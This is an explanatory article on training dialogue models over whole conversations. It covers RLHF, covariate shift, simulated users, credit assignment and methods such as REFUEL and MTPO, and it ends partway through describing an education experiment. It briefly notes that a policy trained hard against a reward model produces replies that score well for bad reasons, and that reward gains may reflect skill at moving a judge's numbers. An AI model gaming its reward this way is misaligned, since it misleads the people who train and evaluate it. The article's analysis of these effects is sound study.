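# Training dialogue models on whole conversations: why it needs fresh interaction data, and what that data costs to collect from real users

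## What does it mean to train a model on whole conversations?

A dialogue model is a language model that people use by exchanging messages with it, as they do with ChatGPT or Claude. Its developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The network can then write, but it has not yet been trained to reply to messages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, named George W. Bush and then went on to discuss senators, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

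Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements of replies into a score and trains the model to write replies that score well. It usually improves one reply at a time. But much of what people want from a dialogue model takes several exchanges, such as helping a student understand a lesson or tracking down a fault in a program, and a reply that looks good by itself can lead the conversation in the wrong direction. Training on whole conversations is meant to improve the conversation as a unit. This requires conversations in which the model itself has taken part, with someone replying to it.

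### RLHF, one reply at a time

Later work builds on the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers first wrote good replies to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of some 33,000 prompts, the labellers then ranked four to nine replies that the models had produced.

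From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number r(x, y). They fitted it so that the gap between two scores gives the odds that a labeller prefers one reply to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that about 73 labellers in 100 would choose the higher-scoring reply.

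The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, without any human labels. The model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model only approximates the labellers and a policy trained hard enough against it will produce replies that score well for bad reasons. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to that of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time.

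Ouyang and colleagues call the training set-up a "bandit environment", after the slot machine. It presents one customer prompt, takes one reply, gives one reward and ends the episode. The reply has no effect on which prompt comes next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise describes the entire response as a single action that earns a single reward.

The training data can still include conversations, because a prompt can contain one. In the collection procedure that Lambert describes, a labeller may choose between two replies at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen one. Developers can then unroll the transcript into many training prompts, each containing the conversation up to a given turn. A model trained this way is trained on plenty of multi-turn text, but its replies don't affect later turns. The fifth prompt stays the same whatever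 the model writes in answer to the fourth, and it ends with a user message that somebody wrote in response to a different reply.

### The conversation as a decision process

The many-step version accounts for how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work on multi-turn interaction, sets out the formalism, which comes from reinforcement learning. In plain dialogue, the state is the transcript up to and including the user's latest message, and the action is the assistant's whole next reply. The transition to a new state adds that reply and the user's next message to the transcript. It is random because the same reply might lead one person to thank the assistant, another to correct it and a third to leave. A reward can follow each reply, or there may be just one at the end, when it becomes clear whether the user got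 what they came for.

Write s for a state, a for a reply and u for a user message. The probability of a given conversation is then a product of alternating factors:

P(u₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(u₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(u₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The goal of training is to find the policy π that maximizes the average total reward over conversations drawn from this product. The developer can compute and change the π factors. The P factors describe the user. Nobody has a formula for them, and the only way to draw a true sample is to show the reply to a person and wait for an answer. If the conversation has a single reply, only the first P factor remains, and the problem becomes ordinary RLHF. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) defines ordinary RLHF as the special case with a horizon of one step.

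A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so one can describe even a single reply as a long series of decisions, and some training methods do. Within a reply, the next state is always the old text plus the token just written, but between replies the user adds tokens that the policy cannot control. Training code has to distinguish these tokens from the agent's own. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method that trains dialogue agents against a simulated user, includes the user's messages in the history that the policy reads but computes the training loss only on the tokens that the agent wrote.

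A dataset labelled "multi-turn" can be either static or interactive. MT-Bench, a widely used test, consists of 80 two-turn dialogues, and Li and colleagues class it as static because the second user message is fixed before the model answers the first. They call a task "interactive" only when the model's reply changes what it sees next, as when a tutor's hint alters the student's next attempt.

### On-policy and off-policy conversations

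Conversation data is on-policy when the current version of the policy wrote the assistant's turns, and off-policy when another model, a person or an older version wrote them. Under this strict definition, every update to the weights makes the conversations collected before it off-policy. Lambert notes that people who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for replies from the current family of models.

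RLHF on unrolled transcripts is only partly on-policy, because the policy writes the reply being scored but the earlier assistant turns come from a log. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, treat such training as off-policy with respect to the histories and call it Static Context RL. In what they call Interactive RL, the policy writes every assistant turn, so the histories include its own mistakes and users' responses to them. The distinction matters because of covariate shift, a difference between the histories a model is given in training and those it is given in use. This distinction disappears when a prompt has no earlier assistant turns, which may be one reason early RLHF recipes could do without it.

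### A request with two meanings

An invented example shows what one-step training can miss. A customer asks a broadband company's assistant, "How do I reset it?" Of every 100 customers who ask this, 60 mean the router and 40 mean the account password.

The assistant can immediately give instructions for the router, which succeeds with 60 customers in 100, or it can ask which of the two the customer means. Suppose 10 customers in 100 lose patience when asked and leave, regardless of what they wanted, and the assistant serves 95% of the rest correctly. Asking then succeeds with 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of customers.

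The advantage of asking depends on what happens after the question. If more than about 37% of customers left when asked, answering at once would be the better policy. It would also be better if 90 customers in 100 meant the router, at 90% against 85.5% for asking. So the text of the question alone doesn't determine whether it is a good reply.

Suppose raters see only the customer's message and the two candidate replies, and understand the message as customers do. Sixty in 100 will then think of the router, and will compare complete and correct instructions with a question that contains no information. If those 60 choose the instructions and the other 40 choose the question, the reward model will score the instructions about 0.4 higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and training will push the policy towards the instructions, which fail 40% of the time.

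Two details of labelling practice make this worse. The labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the writer wanted. They were also told to skip any input where the task was very unclear, and those are the requests for which a clarifying question is most useful. Reward models show a related bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models it tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to one that opened with an admission of uncertainty. That test covered hedging rather than clarifying questions, so it is only suggestive here.

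### Judging the reply or judging the conversation

Lang and colleagues argue that the quality of a reply depends on the replies that follow it. When a chatbot lacks the information to respond well, asking for details might be better than answering, but a rater can hardly tell without seeing how the user reacts to the question and what the chatbot does next. Similarly, a seller who opens with too high a price can seem to have made a mistake when the opening is judged alone, yet it can be part of a strategy that raises the final price. They therefore ask for feedback that compares two finished conversations from the same starting point and judges which went better. A conversation-level reward improves whatever outcome its designer picked, which in the pricing example benefits the seller. In a simulated lesson, with one model teaching and another playing the student, their multi-turn methods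 clearly outperformed single-turn baselines.

Feedback on whole conversations provides little information for the effort of collecting it. A labeller who ranks nine replies to one prompt produces 36 pairwise comparisons, while two complete conversations produce only one, which doesn't show which reply made the preferred conversation better.

Seeing the whole conversation also does not guarantee that raters choose the better reply. In the broadband case, if we pair a direct-answer conversation with one that began with the question, both succeed in 51.3% of pairs, only the one with the question succeeds in 34.2%, only the direct answer succeeds in 8.7%, and both fail in 5.8%. If raters settle every tie in favour of the direct answer because it is less trouble for the customer, it wins 65.8% of comparisons despite its lower success rate. A majority vote gives a slight preference the same weight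 as the difference between success and failure. Training will favour asking only if the feedback records whether each conversation succeeded, or if someone averages outcomes over users before comparing the two replies.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, score a model's response by averaging over users. They suspect that single-turn labelling is why chat models so often presume one reading of an ambiguous request, but they call this speculation and test only the remedy. They use real search queries for which several annotators had recorded different correct answers, and let each answer represent one user. Each user replies to a candidate question, the model then answers, and the question's score depends on how many users get the answer they expected. They score direct answers the same way and prefer them in a tie.

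The table compares two ways of training systems that always ask a question. One uses preferences from an existing reward model that had learned from single-turn comparisons, and the other uses these "double-turn" preferences. The scores are F1, which measures how much the answers given overlap with the answers expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Base model | Single-turn preferences | Double-turn preferences |
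|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The gain is consistent, but part of it may not come from looking ahead. The double-turn score checks answers against the same kind of reference list as the final test, an advantage the off-the-shelf reward model lacked. A variant that also looked one exchange ahead, but scored questions by how probable they made the right answers, reached only 27.2 on Llama 2, below the single-turn figure. Language models, rather than people, played the users and replied whenever the question fitted the ambiguity, so no user left the conversation as one might in the broadband case.

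There is also evidence that training on whole conversations can leave a model asking too few questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies dialogues in which the policy may need several questions to work out which object a user means. ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method designed for multi-turn tasks, stopped after the right number of questions in 64.7% of the cases that needed two and 34.2% of those that needed three. A model trained only to imitate an oracle did so in 89.1% and 66.7%. Most of ArCHer's errors in these cases came from answering too early, usually by one question. Treating the whole conversation as the unit of training defines the goal, but a given algorithm can still fall well short of it.

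### Who writes the user's turns?

Many-step training needs the user's response to what the model says. One-step RLHF doesn't, because its episodes end before the user speaks again. A company's old logs hold real customer messages, but if the assistant gave a customer router instructions, the log doesn't show how that customer would have responded to a question instead. A paid labeller or an actual user can supply the missing message, but the conversation then has to run in real time with a working copy of the model. Lambert points out that collecting multi-turn preferences stops being practical if the person who writes the prompts cannot also judge the replies.

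Another language model can also play the user, at any time and in as many conversations as needed. Wang and colleagues model the real user and the simulated user with separate transition rules, and the difference between the rules can change which reply is best. In the version of the broadband case where 90 in 100 customers mean the router, answering at once succeeds with 90% of real customers and asking a question first succeeds with 85.5%. If simulated customers never lose patience, asking first succeeds with 95% of them, and a policy trained on them would learn to ask even though answering at once works better with real customers.

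## Why are recorded conversations not enough?

A company that has run an assistant for a year has plenty of logged conversations with real customers about real problems, but these logs have two separate gaps as training data for the next model. The first is covariate shift, which arises because the new model behaves differently from the old one, so its conversations reach points that the logs rarely cover. The second is that the logs don't show how users would have answered replies that the old model didn't send.

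The broadband assistant has both problems. Suppose the logs come from a model that nearly always gave router instructions, and the developer wants a new model to ask which reset the customer means. Customers will answer "the account one" or "what's the difference?", and the new model will have almost no examples of how to continue from there. The developer also needs to know beforehand how many customers will leave when asked, and the logs contain little evidence of that either. These gaps have to be filled separately, because even if an expert wrote the ideal next reply for every history in the logs, the developer would know no more about how customers react to the question.

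### Copying an expert who rarely goes wrong

The argument about covariate shift comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In the usual example, the expert is a careful driver who stays in the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge of the road. A network trained on them can match the driver almost perfectly on the recorded road, but then drift slightly in use and reach a position where the view of the road is unlike any in the recordings.

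*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. The worst case over T steps is T²ε mistakes (a result from Ross and Bagnell, 2010, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*), rather than the roughly Tε one might expect. The extra factor of T arises because a mistake at the start can leave the learner in unfamiliar situations for all the remaining steps, and it may get every one of them wrong.

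Growth of this kind does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, each output from the one before. In training the program always sees the correct previous output, and in use it sees its own. The expected number of mistakes is then

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

For an error rate of 5% this works out as follows.

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if errors did not spread (Tε) | Mistakes in the example | Worst case (T²ε) |
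|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.07 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 6.05 | 20 |

The example stays well under the worst case, but going from 5 steps to 10 still triples the number of mistakes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that first trains a policy on the expert's recordings. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached. The algorithm adds those answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. In the early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, because a poor policy reaches situations that a better one won't.

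If the final policy errs with probability ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows in proportion to T. If one mistake spoils everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. Both cases occur in dialogue. A customer who wanted the password and got router instructions may say so, which wastes one exchange, or may close the window and end the conversation.

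DAgger also needs an expert on call and an environment that responds to what the learner does, and no log provides either. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where the computer works out the next situation at no cost, but in a conversation a user has to supply it.

### How much a small difference can matter

Wang and colleagues apply the argument to dialogue. They compare the policy that generated the logs with a new one over conversations of H assistant turns, numbered from 0. Their ε_t measures the distance between the two policies' reply probabilities at turn t. It is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible replies, averaged over the old policy's histories, and it ranges from 0, for identical policies, to 2.

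Let Δ_t be the same kind of distance between the histories that the two policies have produced by turn t. Both start from the same user messages, so Δ_0 = 0. At each turn the policies can push the histories apart by at most ε_t, and the user's answer can't widen the gap, because the same users answer by the same rule in both cases. This gives

Δ_(t+1) ≤ Δ_t + ε_t

A difference at turn i therefore counts at that turn and at every later one, which makes H − i turns. If no turn earns a reward larger in size than R_max, the two policies' expected total rewards J differ by at most

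|J(π) − J(π_old)| ≤ R_max × [H·ε₀ + (H−1)·ε₁ + … + 1·ε_(H−1)]

If ε = 0.05 at every turn and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.05 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.75 for 5 turns and 2.75 for 10 turns. The maximum total reward is 5 for the shorter conversation and 10 for the longer one, so the possible difference rises from 15% of the maximum to 27.5%.

This is a worst case, which the new model would approach only if almost every departure from the old model's habits led to a conversation in which all the later turns went as badly as they could. The bound also limits how much better the new model can do, because ε measures any difference between the two models, whether or not it is an error. A model that has learned to ask a question where the old one guessed has a large ε and a higher total reward, so the theorem doesn't establish that training on logs makes a model worse. The old model's results put only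 a loose limit on how the new one will do in long conversations, and someone has to run the new model to find out.

The quadratic growth depends, too, on a reward at every turn. If the conversation earns a single score at the end, the same proof leaves a bound of R_max × H × ε, which is 0.25 for 5 turns and 0.5 for 10. Wang and colleagues stress the quadratic result, but in their own experiments only the final turn earns a reward, so the linear bound is the one that applies. (They derive a bound of the same form for errors in a simulated user.)

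Later theory is kinder to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners trained with the log loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. Instead of counting right and wrong actions, it charges the learner log(1/p), where p is the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the paper proves, with probability 1 − δ, that

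D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D is a distance between the learner's whole runs and the expert's, n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The length of a run doesn't appear. So a model may well be able to copy a good assistant from logs even when the conversations are long. But this is a result about copying, and a developer whose old model guessed when it should have asked doesn't want a faithful copy of it.

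### The reply that the old model did not send

If the old model asked its question in 1% of 1,000 logged conversations that begin "How do I reset it?", there are only ten conversations from which to estimate how often asking succeeds. If the true rate is 85.5%, as in the original example, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.855 × 0.145 / 10), or about 0.11. The estimate for answering at once uses the other 990 conversations and has a standard error of 0.016.

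With a standard error of 0.11, the usual 95% range runs from about 64% to 100%. A little under 5% of the time, six or fewer of the ten conversations will succeed, and asking will look no better than router instructions, which succeed 60% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 310 conversations that include the question, which means collecting 31,000 logs from this model. A new model that asked half the time would produce 500 such conversations in 1,000.

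The ten conversations may not be typical either. If the old model asked a question only when a message was unusually muddled, those ten customers differ from the other 990, and more logs from that model will repeat the bias. Reweighting can make rare conversations count for more, but there are still only ten of them. If the old model never asked, there is nothing to reweight. A reward model can still score the question, but its score predicts what raters would think and doesn't show what customers would do.

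Fresh conversations don't automatically solve this problem. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduce REFUEL, a method that trains a model on conversations it has just held. They prove that it can match any policy that the training conversations cover. They measure coverage with two ratios. The first is the probability that the better policy sends a reply divided by the probability that the current policy does, taken for the reply where this ratio is largest. The second is the same ratio for conversation histories. The error term in their guarantee grows with the square root of the product of the two. If the better policy always asks a question and the current one asks it 1% of the time, the ratio is 100 for the question and 100 for the histories that follow it, so the error term is 100 times what it would be with perfect coverage. If the current model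 never asks, its fresh conversations will contain no questions and the guarantee won't apply, so the fresh data has to come from a policy that sometimes tries the other reply.

### What fresh histories added in an experiment

Gao and colleagues also ran the most detailed comparison of old and fresh conversations. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of mostly reasoning problems. Llama-3.1-70B played the user, with instructions to read the dialogue so far and ask the next question, and a reward model scored the finished conversations. The trained model and the original Llama-3-8B then each held five-turn dialogues starting from the same 500 prompts, and GPT-4 judged which model did better at each turn. If the trained model wins 50% of these judgments, it has not improved on the original.

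The experiments used three existing algorithms. DPO learns from which of two replies scored higher, RLOO reinforces replies that score above the average of the others, and REBEL fits the policy to the size of the score difference between two replies. Each algorithm ran on four kinds of training data, and the table gives the win rates averaged over the five turns.

| Training data | RLOO | DPO | REBEL |
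|---|---|---|---|
| Old histories, old last replies | 46.4 | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Old histories, fresh last replies | 44.3 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Fresh histories, fresh last replies | 48.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Old histories up to any turn, then everything fresh to the end | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.2 |

REFUEL has the policy hold a whole conversation with the simulated user, then goes back to a random turn, has the policy try another reply there, and continues that version to the end. Its loss extends REBEL's. REFUEL reached 56.3 after one round of training and 56.6 after two.

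Training on entirely old data left the model slightly worse than the original with all three algorithms. With DPO, letting the policy write the last reply gave the largest improvement, 5.9 points, and making the histories fresh as well added 2.0 points.

With 500 dialogues, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging over five turns reduces the error somewhat, but less than five separate tests would, because the turns come from the same dialogues. A difference between two methods is usually noisier than either result alone. The 2.0-point gain for DPO is therefore weak evidence on its own. But the same change added 3.7 points for RLOO and 2.7 for REBEL, and three gains make a real effect more likely than not.

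Gao and colleagues' table doesn't support their stronger claim that algorithms trained on their own histories "consistently outperform" those that start from old ones, even when the latter train at every turn. RLOO scored 50.2 when trained at every turn on old histories and 48.0 when trained only at the last turn on fresh ones. REBEL did equally well both ways, and only DPO did better with fresh histories, by one point.

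The data in the bottom row of the table is also only partly old, despite the row's name. The conversation before the branching point is old, but after it the policy and the simulated user continue together, so training includes the user's responses to new replies. In the row above, the histories are fresh, but the conversation stops at the last reply, so there is no user response to learn from. Each row therefore fills roughly one of the two gaps, and filling either one seems to have helped by about the same amount. REFUEL fills both and has the best average.

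The closest comparison for the effect of histories alone is between REFUEL's first round and REBEL in the bottom row, because both use the same form of update and play conversations out to the end.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, old histories up to any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, first round | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

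REFUEL is behind at the first turn, where there is no history, and ahead by 4 to 5 points from the third turn on. Covariate shift would produce this pattern, but so would the difference in the lengths of the training dialogues. In the old-history set, 54% of dialogues had one turn and 3% had five, while in REFUEL's set each length made up about 20%. The old-history set therefore had roughly 2,000 five-turn dialogues, and REFUEL's had 12,700. A model trained on six times as many fifth turns should be better at them, regardless of who wrote the earlier replies. A run on old conversations with the lengths evened out would have separated the two explanations.

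The paper's best-known result, that the 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL beats Llama-3.1-70B in long dialogues, needs similar care. It holds at the fourth turn (57.2 against 53.0) and the fifth (58.6 against 55.4), but over all five turns the larger model is ahead, 61.2 to 56.6. GPT-4 preferring a reply also doesn't mean the reply is correct. In a dialogue the paper uses to show how concise REFUEL's replies are, the model wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm.

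### When the user's questions are fixed in advance

Gao and colleagues ran a second experiment with no simulated user. The policy answered questions taken in a fixed order from existing dialogues, so its answers could not change the next question. This is unrealistic but useful because no user responses are missing, so any benefit from fresh histories comes from the model practising on its own earlier replies. The questions also come from the same datasets for every method, so differences in length should matter much less than before.

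The researchers used UltraInteract again, along with Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The win rates below compare whole dialogues with the original model's.

| Method | Anthropic HH | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, last reply, old histories | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, last reply, fresh histories | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, every turn, old histories | 78.6 | 34.4 |
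| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

When only the last reply was trained, fresh histories raised the win rate by 0.6 points on HH and 3.0 on UltraInteract. RLOO gave almost the same gains, 0.5 and 3.0. The standard error of a single win rate is about 2 points, so the HH result is indistinguishable from zero. These averages probably understate the effect on longer dialogues, because 31% of the dialogues in HH and 59% in UltraInteract have only one turn and so contain no earlier replies.

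The 34.4 is odd because it means training made the model much worse than the original. RLOO fell to 33.3 in the same condition. Old histories can't be the whole cause, because the same histories gave 70.4 when REBEL trained only the last reply. REFUEL's 45-point lead over the run that scored 34.4 therefore doesn't measure covariate shift. Its lead over REBEL with fresh histories, 2.6 points on HH and 6.2 on UltraInteract, is a fairer figure, though it reflects training at every turn rather than only the last.

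### Old logs against a live simulator

Wang and colleagues compared static and interactive training directly. They trained Gemma-3-4B, another small open model, on two tasks: tutoring a student through a maths problem, and editing a document with a user who gave vague instructions. The static version trained on recorded conversations in which Qwen3-235B, a very large model, simulated the user. The interactive version trained on live conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that was only prompted to act as a user. Both versions used the same algorithm, and Qwen3-235B simulated the user in the test. Each figure below is the average of three runs on 200 problems, with the spread between runs. BLEU measures how closely the final document matches the wording of a reference text, out of 100.

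| Training | Maths accuracy (%) | Document editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Static | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Interactive, prompted user | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Interactive, user trained on Qwen3-235B's messages | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

On maths, interactive training with the prompted user beat static training by 4.3 points, a little over twice the standard error implied by the spread between runs. On document editing, it scored 7.7 points lower than static training, a gap of about six standard errors, and left the model worse than it was before training. The paper's claim that interactive training consistently outperforms the static baseline holds only for the last row, where the lead in editing is 0.8 points, within the spread between runs.

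The recorded conversations had the advantage of containing messages from the same simulated user that the test employed. The prompted user gave the policy fresh histories, but its messages were unlike that user's. Fresh histories seem to have mattered more for maths, and matching the test's user more for editing. A company faces a similar choice between its own logs, in which real customers answer an old model, and a simulator, in which invented customers answer the current one.

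Wang and colleagues argue that the gains come from training the model on its own mistakes, which teaches it to recover from them. In one of their case studies, a user asks the untrained model for the domain of √(√(x² − 16) − 3). The model wrongly combines the two constants to get x² − 19, and it still hasn't recovered after 14 turns, despite repeated corrections. The model in the last row of the table reads the expression correctly in its first reply, so it has no error to recover from. Of the 29 problems that this model solved and the untrained one failed, Wang and colleagues put 62% down to solving the problem directly, 24% to reading its structure correctly and 14% to better algebra. None of these is recovery from an earlier error, so the higher score may come mostly from better first answers, which a model could also learn without fresh histories.

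## How does the outcome of a conversation train its single replies?

Suppose an assistant sends ten replies, the customer leaves satisfied and the conversation gets a score of 1. Training changes the probability of each reply, so the algorithm needs a rule for sharing that score among the ten. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The conversation would score 1 even if one reply solved the customer's problem, eight made no difference and one nearly made the customer leave.

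Judging single replies by a conversation's outcome gets harder as conversations get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, notes that if every step shares one final score, a mistake at turn 3 means that dozens of correct steps after it get the same penalty. The main training methods deal with this differently and need different things from the user. Some can learn from a conversation that happened once, while others need two conversations that start the same way, or a user who can go back to an earlier point and continue from there.

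### Giving every reply the same credit

The simplest rule credits every reply with the whole score. Policy-gradient methods work this way when a conversation has only a final score. The policy holds the conversation to the end, and the update then moves its weights in the direction

(R − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + …]

Here R is the final score, b is a baseline (roughly the expected score), and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes reply a more likely after history s. The update makes every reply in the conversation more likely if R is above b and less likely if R is below b.

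PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network to predict the baseline. This value network can give a different baseline at each point in the conversation. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the extra network. The policy produces several attempts from the same start, and each attempt's credit, or advantage, depends on how it compares with the others. *ICPO* (2026), a variant for multi-turn conversation, uses the standard formula:

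A = (r − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four broadband customers open with "How do I reset it?" and three of them get the help they need. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful conversation gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73. In the failed conversation, the assistant asked which reset the customer meant, learned that it was the account password, and then sent a dead link. The question and the link both receive −1.73, so training makes both less likely.

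Over enough conversations, this kind of error cancels out. Asking succeeds with 85.5% of customers and answering at once with 60%, so a policy that does each half the time succeeds with about 73%. Conversations that contain the question succeed more often than that on average, so the question's credit is positive in the long run. In any one batch, though, the credit is very noisy. With eight conversations of each kind, the 25.5-point difference in success rate has a standard error of about 21 points. Smaller effects take far more data to detect. If a better wording of a later reply raises the success rate from 83% to 88%, the difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 conversations with each wording.

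GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every conversation has the same score, because all the advantages are zero. A policy that always asked the question would succeed with all eight customers in about 29% of groups.

### Scoring the conversation as it goes

Scoring each reply separately is one way to reduce the noise. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) adapts GRPO to do this while keeping the average credit of a dialogue's turns equal to the credit of the dialogue. If there is only one score for the whole dialogue, the formula still gives that score to every turn, so the method needs more information to score replies separately.

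Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, get it from a simulated user in an emotional-support conversation. Three numbers record how far the user still is from feeling supported, and a language model acting as judge updates them after each reply. The reply's reward is the fall in the distance from zero:

r_t = d_(t−1) − d_t, where d = √(x² + y² + z²)

These rewards add up to the total fall in distance over the conversation. MICA combines each reply's own reward with the rewards that come after it, so it can also credit a reply whose benefit appears later. The table gives scores on EMPA, a test of such conversations, for three sizes of an open model, averaged over three runs. REINFORCE++ is another policy-gradient method.

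| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, one score per conversation | 33.7 | 56.8 | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++, one score per conversation | 33.6 | 57.2 | 74.2 |
| REINFORCE++, a score for every reply | 36.9 | 62.8 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 41.5 | 68.4 | 84.2 |

The most useful comparison is between the two REINFORCE++ rows, where scoring every reply added 3 to 6 points. But the training reward comes from the same framework as the test, so some of the gain may reflect skill at moving those three numbers. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the 32B model scored 75.7 with MICA and 74.6 with GRPO.

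*EIBench* (2026) likewise bases its turn rewards on changes in a simulated user's emotional state. No such running record exists for a real customer. A judge model could estimate one from the transcript, but the rewards would then be only as accurate as its estimates.

### Comparing two whole conversations

People often find it easier to say which of two conversations went better than to score either one. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Shani and colleagues, introduces MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), an algorithm that uses such comparisons. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting context, and a preference model, already trained on judged pairs, gives the probability that the first is better.

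To turn that into credit for a single reply, MTPO uses a Q-function, an estimate of how well the rest of the conversation will go if the policy sends a given reply now. In ordinary reinforcement learning this is an expected reward. Shani and colleagues define it as an expected preference:

Q(s, a) = E[ P(finished conversation preferred to one by π′) − α × (distance from μ, summed over the remaining turns) ]

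The expectation averages over the ways the conversation could continue after reply a. The rival policy π′ is normally the current policy, so the model's conversations are compared with others it generated. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, weighted by α.

In the broadband case, suppose the policy asks the question half the time, and raters prefer a success to a failure and choose at random when both conversations end the same way. Without the penalty, Q is 0.56 for asking and 0.44 for answering at once. Each value is the probability that raters prefer a conversation with that reply to one drawn at random from the same policy.

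The rival conversation starts from the beginning, even if the reply being judged comes at turn seven. Shani and colleagues do this because a good policy should beat every alternative, including those that would never have reached the same point. If a teacher has bored a student for six turns, even a fairly good seventh reply will have a low Q, because most other lessons went better.

The update multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(ηQ), where η is a step size, and pulls the result towards the reference policy:

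π_new(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s)^(αη) × π(a | s)^(1−αη) × e^(ηQ(s, a))

Repeating this leads to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty is included. Such an equilibrium exists even if people prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A. The more familiar aim, finding the policy with the highest score, assumes that a single score can explain all the preferences, and no score can explain a cycle like that.

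The convergence proof covers the tabular case, in which the policy stores separate probabilities for every history and the algorithm knows the Q-values exactly. After t rounds, the distance between the policy and the equilibrium, measured as a KL divergence, is at most

32 × H × Q_max² / (α² × (t + 1))

for conversations of H turns, where Q_max bounds the size of the Q-values. This is a very loose guarantee at any practical scale. With ten turns, Q_max = 1 and α = 0.01, the largest penalty weight in the researchers' final settings, the bound after 50,000 rounds is 64. It takes about 3.2 million rounds to bring it down to 1. The theorem says where the algorithm is heading, but the evidence that it works with a language model has to come from experiments.

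### Lessons and car sales

For the main experiment, Shani and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue. They prompted Gemini, Google's large model, to write lessons in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis to a student. The student likes to learn in a particular way, such as through class discussion, and may get rude or anxious if taught differently. The teacher doesn't know in advance how the student likes to learn. The researchers then trained two small models on these lessons, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. They trained the teacher further with MTPO, using preferences from Gemini.

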